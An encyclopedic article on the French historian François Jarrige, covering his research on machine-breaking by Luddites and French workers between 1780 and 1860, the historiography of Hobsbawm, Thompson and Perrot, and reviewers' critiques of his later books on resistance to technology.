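# François Jarrige's history of machine-breaking and its use in debates about AI

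## Who is François Jarrige, and how were machine-breakers seen before his work?

François Jarrige is a French historian who teaches at the University of Burgundy in Dijon. He studies industrialisation, labour, energy and the people who objected to new technology. His first large subject was machine-breaking, the deliberate destruction of machines by workers or crowds during a dispute over work, wages or trade customs. Such disputes recurred in Britain and France between 1780 and 1860. For a long time afterwards, most historians and economists treated machine-breaking as a mistake. In their view, the machines came anyway, and the people who smashed them had failed to see where history was going. Jarrige belongs to a line of historians who reject that view. Their work now has readers outside history departments because people often bring up the Luddites when they argue about artificial intelligence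 (AI), some using the name as an insult and others applying it to themselves with pride. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines from 1811 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd.

### The historian and his books

Jarrige studied history and philosophy at the University of Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, where he wrote his doctoral thesis under the historian Christophe Charle. The 797-page thesis covered machine-breaking in France, England and Belgium from 1780 to 1860. He defended it on 8 December 2007 before a jury that included Eric Hobsbawm, the British historian who had reopened the subject half a century earlier. After temporary posts at Angers and Le Mans, Jarrige moved to Burgundy in September 2010.

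The thesis became a 372-page book, *Au temps des « tueuses de bras »* (2009), or "In the time of the 'arm-killers'". The arm-killers are the machines, though an English reader may take them for the rioters. French uses "bras", arms, for workers much as English uses "hands", and "tueuse" is feminine because "machine" is. The title of a dissertation Jarrige wrote in 2003 makes this meaning clear, since it moves from the "arm-killer" to the "machine apprivoisée", the tamed machine.

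In the same year he published *Face au monstre mécanique* ("Facing the mechanical monster"), a short history of resistance to technology for general readers. *Technocritiques* (2014) takes its title from a French term for ideas and practices that question technological development. He and Thomas Le Roux wrote a history of industrial pollution (2017), which MIT Press published in English as *The Contamination of the Earth*. *On arrête (parfois) le progrès* (2022) is about history and degrowth, and *La ronde des bêtes* (2023) is about the animals that continued to power machinery in the age of steam.

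### What the Luddites did

The stocking frame, a knitting machine, was about two centuries old when the knitters of Nottinghamshire began their campaign against it in 1811. They were in dispute with the hosiers, the merchants who gave out work and often rented out the frames. In *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, Carl Griffin lists the complaints: low piece rates, workers without an apprenticeship, payment in goods instead of cash, and large frames that made inferior stockings called "cut-ups".

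In February and early March 1811, the knitters in the village of Arnold took the jack-wires out of the frames without breaking anything and left the wires in local churches as leverage for better terms. The hosiers did not give way. On 11 March a large crowd of knitters gathered in Nottingham market place. The magistrates dispersed it, and that night some of the same people destroyed about 60 frames at Arnold. In November a group attacked the house of a hosier called Hollingworth at Bulwell. One of the attackers died from a gunshot, but the rest got in and smashed the furniture and all the wide frames, leaving the standard frames alone.

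The attacks spread from the villages around Nottingham to Derbyshire and Leicestershire, and early in 1812 to the north, where the machines and grievances were different. Around Huddersfield and Leeds the rioters were croppers, skilled men who sheared the raised nap off woollen cloth by hand, and they attacked the shearing frames that mechanized this work. In Lancashire and Cheshire rioters attacked power looms, and machine-breaking combined with food riots and radical politics. The worst violence was in Yorkshire. Some 300 people wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury on 9 April. Three days later a military guard beat off an attack on William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died. Croppers then assassinated another mill-owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from Huddersfield market.

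The shared name made these regional campaigns look like a single army under "General Ludd". Griffin traces the name to a Ned Lud who broke stocking frames in Leicester in 1779, but others doubt that he existed.

Parliament answered with an emergency act that raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. Officials and leading hosiers in Nottingham offered £2,000 in rewards for informers. The government also sent soldiers, 12,000 according to Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952), more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808 to fight Napoleon's armies. Frame-breaking around Nottingham continued into March 1812 despite the troops and the new law, but by Griffin's account, repression and the strength of the mechanised factories eventually stopped organised machine-breaking in the cloth trades.

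The last great wave of English machine-breaking came in 1830, when farm labourers from Kent to Wiltshire and in East Anglia destroyed threshing machines, demanded higher wages and poor relief, and sent threatening letters in the name of "Swing". The courts dealt with 1,976 cases, of which 19 ended in execution, 505 in transportation to Van Diemen's Land (now Tasmania) and 644 in prison.

### Ignorant or merely obsolete

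Later generations judged the machine-breakers by how events turned out. Liberals held that the rioters had misunderstood economics, because a machine that saves wages frees money for other work, so that output grows and most people gain. Employers made this argument, but so did William Cobbett, the leading radical journalist of the day, who put it to the Luddites in 1816. By 1831, though, he had turned against threshing machines. Historians adopted both the argument and its tone. Hobsbawm found that a 1950 book, which he otherwise thought excellent, still described Luddism as a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie" (a Jacquerie is a peasant revolt). He thought such phrases reflected the belief of nineteenth-century economic writers that workers must learn "not to run their heads against economic truth".

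Marxists reached a similar verdict for different reasons. They saw industrial capitalism as a necessary stage on the way to socialism and factory workers as the people who would bring socialism about, so they thought hand-workers who fought the machine had picked the wrong enemy. Marx wrote in *Capital* that workers needed time and experience to learn to distinguish the machine from capital's use of it. Many labour historians, Marxist or not, also ranked early riots by how closely they resembled later trade unions and parties. The historian Michelle Perrot observed in a 1978 article, *Les ouvriers et les machines en France*, that in France this habit reduced the first generations of workers to a kind of prehistory, the infant babbling of the labour movement.

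*Ludd est de retour*, a review of Jarrige's two books in the French journal Contretemps, sums up both clichés about the Luddites, who were seen at best as reactionaries who knew the harm they did and at worst as idiots who did not understand the march of history. The reviewer is openly hostile to industrial technology and the summary is polemical, but it is close to the view Hobsbawm complained of in 1952.

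### Hobsbawm, Thompson and Perrot

The three historians Jarrige builds on all came out of the communist left, so the Marxist cliché was corrected partly from within that tradition.

Hobsbawm asked what workers were trying to achieve when they broke machines. Sometimes the machine threatened their jobs, but in many eighteenth-century disputes they had no objection to the machine itself and broke it because it was expensive and belonged to their employer. Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". Miners in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise. In 1765 they smashed machines and set fire to coal, and won the freedom to choose their employer when the yearly contract ran out.

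Hobsbawm used a letter written by the town clerk of Nottingham in 1814 to explain why knitters broke frames instead of simply striking. Most knitters who worked for the firm of J. and George Ray owned their frames, so they could hurt the firm by stopping work. Most other hosiers controlled their knitters by renting them the frames, and destroying those frames was probably the best weapon against them. Strike-breakers also could not work a broken machine, which mattered a good deal to badly paid people in scattered villages with no strike fund.

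Even workers who objected to a machine could be selective. Lancashire rioters of 1778–80 spared spinning jennies of up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which were of use only in factories. Hobsbawm warned against reading too much into this, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that workers had yet to learn the difference between a machine and its use by capital. He also denied that machine-breaking always failed. The Wiltshire cloth-shearers' riots of 1802 delayed mechanisation, and after 1830 threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale, although he could not say how much of this was due to the rioters and how much to employers who had never much wanted the machines. He granted that no amount of rioting could have held up industrial capitalism as a whole.

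His account fits the Nottinghamshire knitters better than the Yorkshire croppers, who were attacking the machine that replaced them. Later research has also complicated his view of rioting as what workers did before they had unions. Griffin points out that the Wiltshire cloth workers of 1802 had a short-lived union and took legal action as well as setting fire to mills.

Hobsbawm wrote mostly about the rioters' tactics. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) has more about what they believed they were entitled to. In his preface Thompson set out to rescue the Luddite cropper and the hand-loom weaver, among others, from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He conceded that their trades may have been dying and that their hostility to industrialism may have looked backwards. But he refused to judge whether they had been right by later history alone, because,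 unlike their judges, they had lived through the upheaval.

Thompson's interpretation of Luddism centres on a change in the law. Old statutes had restricted who could work in the cloth trades, and workers expected magistrates and Parliament to enforce them. Parliament instead repealed them, and in 1809 it dropped the ban on hiring people without an apprenticeship in the woollen trades. Mass petitions, one with a reported 130,000 signatures, failed. Thompson therefore saw Luddism, in a passage Griffin quotes, as the crisis point at which the state gave up paternalist law and imposed laissez-faire "against the will and conscience of" working people. On this reading, the knitters and croppers of 1811–12 had grounds for thinking that the employers were the ones who had broken the rules.

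Thompson called the beliefs behind such protest a "moral economy", meaning shared popular ideas about fair prices, wages and customs, which crowds acted to defend. He developed the idea most fully in a later article on food riots, but it also fits machine-breaking fairly well. For example, a crowd that smashes every wide frame in a house but leaves the standard ones is enforcing a rule about how people should make stockings.

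Thompson also answered the economists. He accepted that average material standards in England rose slightly between 1790 and 1840, but denied that this settled anything about how people lived through those years. A coal-miner's real wages might rise while longer and harder shifts wore him out before he was forty. The liberal case against the Luddites relies heavily on averages, which can improve even as a particular trade collapses.

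In *Les machines en procès* (2010), a review of Jarrige's book, Liliane Perez writes that he took from Hobsbawm the refusal to see machine-breaking as a plain rejection of machines, and from Thompson the view that a working class grows out of a much more complicated experience of work than the arrival of factories. But Hobsbawm and Thompson wrote chiefly about England, and Thompson was wary of generalising even to Scotland.

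Very little had been written about French resistance to machinery. Perrot noted that the historian C. Schmidt had called for a systematic inquiry into it in 1913, and that almost nobody had responded. She found two good articles by an American, F. E. Manuel, and some scattered notes. She blamed this neglect on an idealised picture of rural France, as well as the preference for organised labour movements.

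In her own article, Perrot asked instead why employers bought machines. French employers were in no hurry to do so, since labour was cheap and plentiful and machines were expensive. She found that they often decided to buy them during or just after a strike. Her best example is the cloth-shearers of Sedan, in the Ardennes, who knew they were hard to replace. They controlled wages, kept apprenticeships for their sons, held down the pace of work and boycotted workshops that defied them. Napoleon's minister of the interior sent an industrialist to investigate, and the industrialist reported that the manufacturers wanted English-style shearing machines but feared riots, and that the machines would end the shearers' "seditious spirit". At Lodève in 1845, the manufacturers locked out weavers who were asking for higher pay, then pooled their money to buy machines.

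Perrot drew here on the American economist Stephen Marglin, who had argued that employers mechanised mainly to gain control over their workers. She called the thesis controversial, and her own evidence is mixed. Workers at Châteauroux who petitioned in 1816 for the removal of machines said that manufacturers had bought them because labour was short. But the cases of Sedan and Lodève show that some owners wrote that they wanted machines to impose discipline, so workers who resisted that discipline had understood their employers' aims.

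### How "luddite" came into French

In 1978 Perrot wrote of English "luddisme" as something her fellow historians would recognise. According to Contretemps, the word was hardly used in France until 2006, if it was known at all. That is somewhat too strong, since the French scholarly essay *Le Luddisme* had already surveyed the subject in 2001, but it seems about right for the general public.

One likely reason is that the literature was in English. *Une armée de justiciers*, a pamphlet edition of Thompson's chapter on the Luddites, dates the first French translation of his book to 1988. Hobsbawm's essay was not translated until 2006, more than fifty years after it was published. The French also didn't need "Luddite" as an insult, because anyone who objected to a motorway or a nuclear plant was told, and still is, that they wanted to go back to candles.

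Then, in 2006, three books on the subject appeared in French. Jarrige, Vincent Bourdeau and Julien Vincent published *Les Luddites*, on machine-breaking, political economy and history. Nicolas Chevassus-au-Louis published *Les Briseurs de machines*, whose subtitle runs from Ned Ludd to José Bové, the farmer famous for helping to destroy genetically modified crops. The third was a translation of the American writer Kirkpatrick Sale's history of the Luddites. Activists were also spreading the name. People who smashed biometric machines at Gif-sur-Yvette, near Paris, had painted "Ludd est de retour" ("Ludd is back") on a wall the day before, and opponents of nanotechnology rallied under the word. So many French readers first met "Luddite" in a work of history or as a name that protesters had chosen for themselves, while English speakers had long known it mainly as a term of abuse.

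These books of 2006 dealt largely with England. France had also had machine-breakers, in trades including textiles, printing and farming, but no historian had yet written a full-length study of them. Readers had only Perrot's article, which she herself called superficial because so much research was missing, and a handful of older pieces.

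## What did machine-breakers in Britain and France do, and what did they want?

Jarrige's *Au temps des « tueuses de bras »* filled that gap, and it compared France with England and Belgium instead of treating it as a late copy of England. Jarrige argues that industrial society came out of constant confrontation between rival practices and rival ideas of how people should live and work, and that the process was neither linear nor inevitable. He examines each trade separately because reactions differed greatly between trades, even in the same decades. Perez, who reviewed the book, thinks this attention to variety is probably its greatest contribution.

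### Cotton, wool, Paris crafts and threshing

The worst violence in the French cotton industry came early, and most of it was in Normandy. On 14 July 1789, the day Parisians stormed the Bastille, between 200 and 300 woollen workers from the nearby town of Darnétal broke past the troops guarding the bridges over the Seine at Rouen, according to *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005). They went from workshop to workshop in the suburb of Saint-Sever, destroying English and English-style textile machines. At one firm the crowd broke down the door with paving stones and wrecked thirty machines before the firm's workers drove it off with weapons from the owners. The attacks resumed several times up to October. By then crowds had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, hand-powered machines that spun many threads at once.

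According to Perez, Jarrige attributes the Norman riots to the arrival of the machines during an economic crisis. The machines alone do not explain the violence, since the riots did not continue into the next century, when Normandy made what he calls a gentle transition to mechanical spinning mills. Conflicts were even more sporadic in the rest of cotton-working France.

Wool was an older industry with stronger customs. Jarrige relied here on English research linking workers' reactions to how their trade was organised. The most violent workers were in the West Country, where merchants controlled the trade. In Yorkshire, independent artisans rebelled against the move into factories. According to Perez, Jarrige found equally strong contrasts between Verviers (now in Belgium), the north of France and the south. The southern riots were small. Horn puts the total damage from a wave of attacks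 on shearing machines between 1816 and 1821 at two machines, worth 20,000 francs each, with no deaths or convictions. One of the towns was Vienne, south of Lyon. In 2024 Jarrige published an article on its 1819 rising, and in the title he asks whether people were rising up against innovation.

Perez finds the chapter on urban artisans, above all those in Paris, the most original. These artisans were small producers who cared about their independence and the quality of their goods. Printers opposed machines in France but not in England, and their opposition flared up with each revolution. Workers in the decorative trades were also more combative than their English counterparts, because in Paris they were numerous and powerful. The clothing trade mechanised late and with difficulty.

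Perez also objects to this chapter's account of the artisans' techniques. Jarrige repeatedly calls them "traditional" and "immobile", and for the organisation of the artisans' work he draws on descriptions in the eighteenth-century *Encyclopédie*, which Perez considers unreliable. Recent research, especially on the luxury trades, shows that artisans constantly invented new models, alloys, finishes and tools, and that many took out patents. The criticism is fair, and accepting it would strengthen Jarrige's case, because artisans who innovated all the time can hardly have been enemies of innovation. They objected to innovation that saved labour at the expense of their skill, and calling their methods immobile partly accepts the employers' picture of them.

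Threshing machines threatened rural labourers, who beat grain by hand in winter. This work provided up to half of their winter earnings, according to the American Economic Association's summary of *Rage against the Machines*, a study of the Swing riots of 1830 by the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth. They collected data on where English farmers had adopted threshing machines and found more riots in those places. Machines and riots might have had a common cause, such as local poverty, so they used the share of heavy soil in each parish to isolate the part of adoption that came from farming conditions, and still found the link. There was less rioting where labourers could find other work.

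Attacks on threshing machines came later in France and Belgium than in England. Jarrige stresses the crisis of the mid-nineteenth century, when violence against machines was dying down in England. According to Perez's summary, Jarrige sorts the peasants' disturbances into types, then describes how the machines later became the centre of new social networks in the countryside.

### Who the rioters were and how they went about it

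According to Perez's account of Jarrige's evidence, machine-breakers were artisans and journeymen (trained workers employed by a master), not the new factory proletariat that later writers often imagined. Their ideas about work came from close local communities.

The Norman arrest records only partly fit this picture. In a shorter essay, reproduced as a teaching text in Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, Horn cites the historian Jean-Pierre Allinne's figures for the 141 men and 41 women arrested for machine-breaking in the summer of 1789. Fewer than 30 per cent worked in textiles. The largest group, 28 people, were agricultural day labourers, and 16 were soldiers. Many of those arrested were therefore neither factory hands nor craftsmen defending a trade. Horn attributes this to food shortages and collapsing political authority, which made anger about machines inseparable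 from anger about bread and officials.

The women in these crowds had their own reasons to oppose machines, because hand-spinning employed great numbers of women and was among the first tasks that employers mechanised. At Troyes, in Champagne, hundreds of female spinners gathered in 1791 to protest against the introduction of spinning jennies, and Horn records that they kept the machines out of use. He also cites the historian Maxine Berg, who suggests that the loss of women's work was a crucial source of hostility to machinery in England in the 1730s and again in the 1770s.

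Jarrige noticed that workers took great care to dismantle machines so that nobody could repair them. Perez considers this essential because it places machine-breaking within the artisans' own technical culture, which valued careful work and well-assembled parts. The evidence from Normandy is similar. Artisans led the last riots around Rouen, in October 1789, and Horn writes that the crowds took hundreds of jennies apart and then burned the pieces. At the workshop of George Garnett, an Englishman enticed to France to introduce the new machines, rioters burned the wooden parts in public and scattered the metal ones. The burning was partly a public display, but it also prevented Garnett from reassembling his jennies.

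Events at Saint-Étienne, a metalworking town south-west of Lyon, show how a demand could turn into destruction. Jacques Sauvade, a mechanic, had seen new ways of making metal goods in Germany and spent six years trying to reproduce them. In his workshop, a water-powered rolling mill made metal sheets, and stamping dies cut them into tableware, buckles and locks. Horn, who largely follows the historian Ken Alder here, writes that a group of fork-makers gathered outside the workshop early in the evening of 1 September 1789.

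Several municipal officers came to prevent violence. Sauvade, who had invested 5,000 livres in the place, promised to delay perfecting it until the people believed that it offered some hope of work, and to give it up if they never did. He also removed two cylinders that the rolling mill needed and gave them to the mayor for safekeeping. The crowd went home. By the next morning the cylinders had disappeared, and a crowd returned, dismantled the machines and the waterworks, and burned the workshop. Troops arrived too late, perhaps because the authorities wanted them to. That evening some of the fork-makers threatened to beat up one of Sauvade's mechanics and burn his house if he helped to rebuild.

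So for one night the two sides had an agreement, and the mayor held the deposit. Sauvade later claimed that part of the town's commercial elite had approved of the destruction to protect its own position. He had a motive to say this because he was seeking compensation, and he eventually got 1,500 livres. But Saint-Étienne's municipality had already sided with metalworkers in 1785, when they drove out two workers from Liège who had brought a faster way of forging musket barrels.

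### Did the riots open negotiation or hold France back?

Jarrige argues from such encounters, according to Perez, that machine-breaking gave workers, employers and society more widely a way to negotiate technical change. Employers reacted in many ways, and they also cited the riots when they wanted legal protection for fragile businesses. Officials were divided. Even in England, where repression was violent, some listened to the machine-breakers' case and tried to reconcile the parties. Jarrige thinks French workers resorted to conciliation because they had fewer institutions to turn to after the Revolution. Perez suggests that this last point needs more debate.

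Horn argues that the riots of 1789 frightened French manufacturers out of buying machines for about a decade, and that this "threat from below" helped England build a lead. His best evidence comes from Troyes, where a crowd murdered the mayor, Claude Huez, on 9 September 1789. Placards had accused him of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, although the ban would put at least 800 people out of work. Over the following months several leading firms quietly dropped plans to buy water-powered spinning machines of Richard Arkwright's type. When the manufacturers petitioned the National Assembly in 1791, they explained that rioters often attacked such machines.

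English manufacturers faced riots too, but the state protected them. Crowds in Lancashire destroyed machines belonging to James Hargreaves, inventor of the spinning jenny, in the 1760s. He then set up again in Nottinghamshire, which had its own reputation for machine-breaking. Horn contrasts this with Sauvade, who moved his fork-making to the Vosges, far from the metal trades of Saint-Étienne. In the Saylor Academy essay, Horn concludes that French crowds "largely got what they wanted", while English machine-breaking only sped up the changes it was meant to prevent, though he admits that this is an oversimplification.

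There are reasons to doubt how much the riots explain. The Troyes manufacturers were asking the Assembly for money, so they had a motive to blame others for their failure to invest. The earlier historians Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel concluded that workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle to machinery in France. Horn himself lists other problems that held manufacturers back when they tried again under Napoleon, including poor transport, shortages of raw materials and skilled labour, and above all war.

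Horn and Jarrige agree that machine-breaking had real effects but describe them differently. Perez notes that Jarrige keeps his distance from the old claim that machine-breakers made France industrialise late. Calling France late means judging it by England's timetable, and Jarrige's book is about the variety of routes into industry. After the machine-breaking at Troyes, manufacturers moved into linen and into hand-weaving fine cottons, choosing quality over quantity. Horn counts this as a setback, but in Jarrige's terms it looks more like a different way of industrialising that workers had helped to bring about.

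Horn and Jarrige also disagree about dates. Horn thinks France had largely settled its quarrel over machinery by 1791, and that nineteenth-century French machine-breaking mostly shows how important the earlier wave was. This is hard to reconcile with the mid-century crisis that Jarrige insists on. Evidence from England gives some support to Horn's view that riots can slow a technology down. A working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in areas affected by the Swing riots. But this was a regional effect in farming country, and it does not show that riots can set back a national economy.

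### Romilly-sur-Seine and the petitions of 1848

The revolution of February 1848 overthrew the French monarchy and brought in a republic that promised a right to work. On 28 February, officials in Romilly-sur-Seine, a small hosiery town in Champagne, were going through the streets to announce the new regime when a group of workers gathered, shouting "Down with the circular frames!" These were new machines that knitted fabric in a tube. The crowd destroyed nearly a hundred of them, worth 40,000 francs. Jarrige (2009) reconstructs the scene from court records in *Dire le refus des machines*. The workers kept repeating that they would touch no property except the circular frames. People in the street applauded. The police commissioner, who could do nothing, testified that most of the onlookers approved and said that the rioters should be left alone.

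Jarrige thinks that the workers of Romilly saw the destruction as a logical consequence of the Republic and the right to work. But the revolution gave people another way to complain, and he collected about forty petitions that people sent to the authorities in that period to have machines banned or limited. He is careful about what the petitions can prove, because petitioners wrote what they thought officials would listen to, and machines were a less common grievance in 1848 than subcontracting or piece rates.

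Most of the petitions came from trades facing mechanisation, and the most common complaint was about pay. Women in Paris who cut rabbit fur said they used to earn 10 to 12 francs a week and now earned 50 to 75 centimes a day. Nailmakers in the Ardennes said their pay had fallen from at least two francs a day to one franc at most. France was in a severe slump, and Jarrige points out that machines alone cannot explain such falls. They did push wages down in some trades.

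The other main complaint was about fairness. At Châlons, in Champagne, workers protested that a dozen men with machines had all the work while 200 were on the street. In Rouen, carpenters and other workers said that a baron who had built a mechanical sawmill was behaving like a rich man without pity, when he should have been a father to his workers. Jarrige relates this language to Thompson's moral economy, but he rejects the common view that it is the opposite of the market. The petitioners wanted a fair price and equal access to the market, and a machine that gave one man enormous productive power destroyed that equality.

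Some petitioners still demanded an outright ban on machines, and the authorities turned them down with contempt. The commerce ministry told one group of nailmakers that their hatred of machines was senseless and might become criminal. Jarrige finds that petitioners adapted by making demands they could still voice in public. Stocking-makers in the Oise, north of Paris, wanted the business tax on circular frames to rise with each frame's output, and ordinary frames to be exempt. Paris printers asked the government to reserve part of its work for hand presses. Eugénie Avenard, a maker of trimmings, proposed putting the machines in a museum. At Fleury-sur-Andelle, in Normandy, 300 workers suggested that every industrial town have a commission, half theorists and half practical men, to regulate the introduction of machinery.

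Economists objected that a country which limited its machines would lose out to its competitors. Some petitioners responded by proposing limits across Europe. Textile workers in Alsace wanted France to limit machines jointly with the other popular governments of Europe, and a Paris watchmaker asked for a European law against using machines for commerce. Such proposals were more plausible that spring because revolution was spreading across the continent and people were openly discussing a United States of Europe.

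The tax proposals were no more successful than the bans. When a small stocking manufacturer asked in 1849 for a tax on newly invented machines, Charles Kolb-Bernard, the politician who reported on the petition, called such a tax a prohibition on human genius. But he recommended new limits on child labour and Sunday work.

### Why machine-breaking stopped

Repression must have helped end machine-breaking in Britain, but it took a long time to work. British courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813, by Horn's count, and the government built 155 barracks in industrial districts between 1792 and 1815. Yet in 1826 crowds in Lancashire attacked 21 factories and smashed 1,000 looms. The last industrial case in Britain seems to have been an attack on a steam factory in Coventry in 1831.

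Jarrige gives more weight to a change in what workers and their allies believed. From the 1820s, radicals and socialists began to argue that machines could free the worker if society were organised differently. By 1848 this was the standard view on the French left. Even before the riot at Romilly, the workers' newspaper L'Atelier had told its readers not to break machines, and the republican paper La Réforme compared the machine to the miracle of the loaves. The socialist Louis Blanc, who presided over the new government's commission on labour, told workers that a machine that spared people fatigue was an immense benefit, and he blamed the misery it caused on a bad social system. Jarrige argues that this belief discredited machine-breaking by making political reform the only respectable answer to mechanisation.

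The defenders of industry were also teaching workers to accept machinery, which Jarrige calls the pedagogy of machines. Perez reports that he stresses the almost religious character of this effort, since its promoters constantly wrote of catechisms and conversion. In France the state took a leading part, especially after 1848, by promoting manuals. Associations in which graduates of the elite École polytechnique were prominent also took part. The campaign made a hero of Joseph-Marie Jacquard of Lyon, who gave his name to a loom that wove patterns from punched cards. The cult of the lone inventor made workers who protested look backward.

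The reviewer in Contretemps argues that this pedagogy explains why machine-breaking ended in the second half of the century, a question Perrot had left open in 1978. On this view, the industrial bourgeoisie won by making its idea of progress seem natural. This overstates the influence of the teachers, because workers had helped to develop the socialist case for machines. Perez also cites the historian Christine MacLeod's argument that British workers joined in the worship of inventors such as James Watt because it honoured their own skill and ingenuity. Similarly, French hatters' delegates to the 1867 exhibition accepted machines but insisted that the intelligent help of the hand remained indispensable.

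By 1848 the machines had also lost their early technical faults, and their goods were no longer necessarily shoddy. Eighteenth-century workers could argue, often correctly, that machine-made goods were bad, but Jarrige found only one group still using that argument in the petitions of 1848, the weavers of a well-known Norman linen.

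## What has Jarrige said about technology since, up to robots and AI?

Jarrige's research on machine-breaking covers the period up to 1860. He continued the history to the present in two other books, and from 2016 he wrote and spoke about robots, then AI. These later works cover far more ground than his thesis. He also uses them to argue how people should treat technology now, and reviewers have disputed parts of his argument.

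### Three periods of resistance

*Face au monstre mécanique* is a 172-page book that begins in antiquity. Its medieval examples include opposition to large mills. In a blog review of the same title, the computer engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2010) explains that people opposed these mills because they were centralised and expensive, which gave power to lords and merchants and made peasant families less independent.

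Most of the book covers the industrial age, which Jarrige divides into three periods, listed in Contretemps. In the "era of suspicion", up to about 1850, machines had a poor reputation and opposition took many forms. In the "age of industrialism", from 1850 to the Second World War, belief in progress was so strong that it silenced opponents. Since 1950, in the "time of catastrophes", wars, nuclear power and repeated crises have shaken that belief.

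The last period includes a different kind of opponent. A cloth-shearer in 1812 was fighting a machine that threatened his own job, whereas people who object to nuclear power or genetically modified crops fear risks to everyone. Bortzmeyer adds that these later critics are often experts in the techniques they criticise. He objects to the inclusion of Theodore Kaczynski, the American who killed three people with bombs and wrote a manifesto against industrial society, because he thinks citing a murderer alongside the other critics seriously weakens the argument. Kaczynski did oppose industrial technology, so a historian has grounds for including him, but his inclusion shows how broad the category of resister is.

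The Contretemps reviewer admired the book but complained about its vocabulary. French has two words for what English usually calls "technology". "Technique" can mean tools and the skill of using them, which all human societies have. The reviewer wanted Jarrige to reserve "technologie" for the alliance of science and industry that produced the industrial revolution. If a writer uses "technique" for both, opponents can accuse anyone who criticises a nuclear plant of being against tools, and so against humanity.

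Jarrige later drew much the same distinction in *De l'innovation héroïque au Technocène* (2019), although he did not present it as a reply. He describes technique, meaning tools and know-how, as part of what makes us human. "Technologie" meant the science of machines and industrial arts in the early nineteenth century. "Technoscience", a word from the 1970s, refers to huge systems shaped by business that require enormous knowledge and resources. He adds that technique has no essence and is an assemblage of materials, social relations and political and economic power at a particular time. This answers most of the complaint, but he concedes that no definition is accepted by everyone.

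### *Technocritiques* and the politics of technical choices

*Technocritiques* (2014) follows a similar chronology over 420 pages. Simard (2016) notes in *François Jarrige. Technocritiques* that Jarrige took the title word from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. As well as machine-breakers, the book covers Romantic writers, early socialists, Gandhi, dystopian novelists, philosophers such as Simone Weil and Jacques Ellul, and the activists who destroyed genetically modified crops.

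The book also covers the people who defeated the critics of technology. In *François Jarrige, Technocritiques*, Tremblay-Boily (2017) finds the car the most telling example. Early cars belonged to the rich, and the public complained about their speed and danger and campaigned for strict rules. Manufacturers paid for magazines and motoring clubs, organised international exhibitions and, in the United States, bought tram companies to dismantle them. After the First World War, most people thought critics of the car were backward. Sometimes the state used force. When villagers in Savoy resisted a hydroelectric dam in 1946 because it would drive them from their homes, the government sent as many police as the village had inhabitants. Both the liberal bourgeoisie and the communists supported the dam.

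Early in the book, Jarrige makes a general claim that Clément Mabi quotes in *Comment arrêter le progrès* (2016). He writes that the dividing line runs between people who think that techniques are neutral tools and that nobody may question technical progress, and people who see techniques as instruments of power and therefore think they should be criticised. It does not run between supporters and opponents of technique, so somebody can refuse one technique without refusing technique as such. Mabi gives the modern example of protesters against a new airport, who may have nothing against airports but oppose the kind of economic development that this one would serve.

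Jarrige also denies that a technique, once invented, must remain in use. In a passage Zuppiroli quotes in *À quoi bon contester les nouvelles technologies ?*, he says that societies often "disinvent" techniques, and he mentions supersonic airliners, asbestos, the pesticide DDT and the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer. These are good examples of societies giving up things that worked, but none is a case of workers stopping a machine that threatened their jobs. Governments restricted asbestos, DDT and CFCs because of evidence that they harmed health or the environment, and airlines retired Concorde largely for commercial reasons.

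He ends by recommending "inaction and slowing down" as a possible choice. He still wants progress but wants people to stop measuring it by technical change.

### What the critics of *Technocritiques* said

The longest objection is in Contretemps' *À vos ordres Général Ludd ?*, by a reviewer who writes from the revolutionary left. Jarrige asks what machine-breakers, Romantic poets and opponents of technoscience have in common. He answers that they all rejected paths they saw as destructive, and devices they accused of impoverishing or alienating people and jeopardizing the future. The reviewer finds this too vague, and argues that because Jarrige never properly defines criticism of technique, he risks attributing it to people who actually opposed something else.

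Jarrige and the reviewer disagree in part about what machine-breakers opposed. Jarrige writes that they were judging a particular method that threatened their livelihood, and the reviewer agrees. Jarrige then says that in every case they were rejecting forms of power and domination built into the machines. The reviewer replies that the power belonged to capital. In the reviewer's account, employers invested in machines to increase their profits, and the machines gave workers a useful target.

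"In every case" is certainly too strong. Hobsbawm's idea of bargaining by riot fits the Nottinghamshire knitters better, since they worked on stocking frames themselves. At Romilly, though, the rioters did object to the kind of machine.

The same reviewer dislikes Jarrige's "we", as in his remark that we have handed our lives over to machines. The reviewer argues that most people never made that choice, because a small class controls which techniques a society develops. They also point out that it would be odd to tell women's history as a story of refusal, since women have largely had to fight for access to techniques that men excluded them from.

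Jarrige's 2019 article partly meets the first point, though probably not enough to satisfy the Contretemps reviewer. Discussing the Anthropocene, the proposed geological era in which humans transform the planet, he reports with apparent approval the argument that particular groups and countries did the damage, rather than "humanity". But he also finds value in the anthropologist Alf Hornborg's rival term "Technocene", which emphasises heavy technologies more than capitalism itself.

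Mabi's more practical complaint is that the book has nothing on how a society that wants to slow down should decide which techniques to keep. France has tried public debates and citizens' conferences, but opponents often see them as a way to avoid criticism. The omission is serious, and Jarrige could have begun to address it with the commissions on machinery that the petitioners of Fleury-sur-Andelle had proposed. Mabi also thinks that some of Jarrige's comparisons are forced, and asks whether hackers really count as the new Luddites.

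Jarrige is also sympathetic to the resisters, as Bortzmeyer noticed in the earlier book. Jarrige admits this in a passage that Zuppiroli quotes, calling *Technocritiques* a political history written in the light of present concerns and "full of empathy for its protagonists". His openness helps readers allow for his sympathy, but it doesn't give them a way to tell justified refusals from mistaken ones, which a history with so many refusals needs.

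### From robots to AI, 2016 to 2021

In March 2016 Jarrige gave a long interview to the news site Rue89 and the magazine L'Obs. The headline was a question about where the machine-breakers had gone now that there were too many robots and too many screens. That June he wrote an article on robots, subtitled "Innover pour mieux dominer" ("Innovating to dominate better"), for the monthly CQFD.

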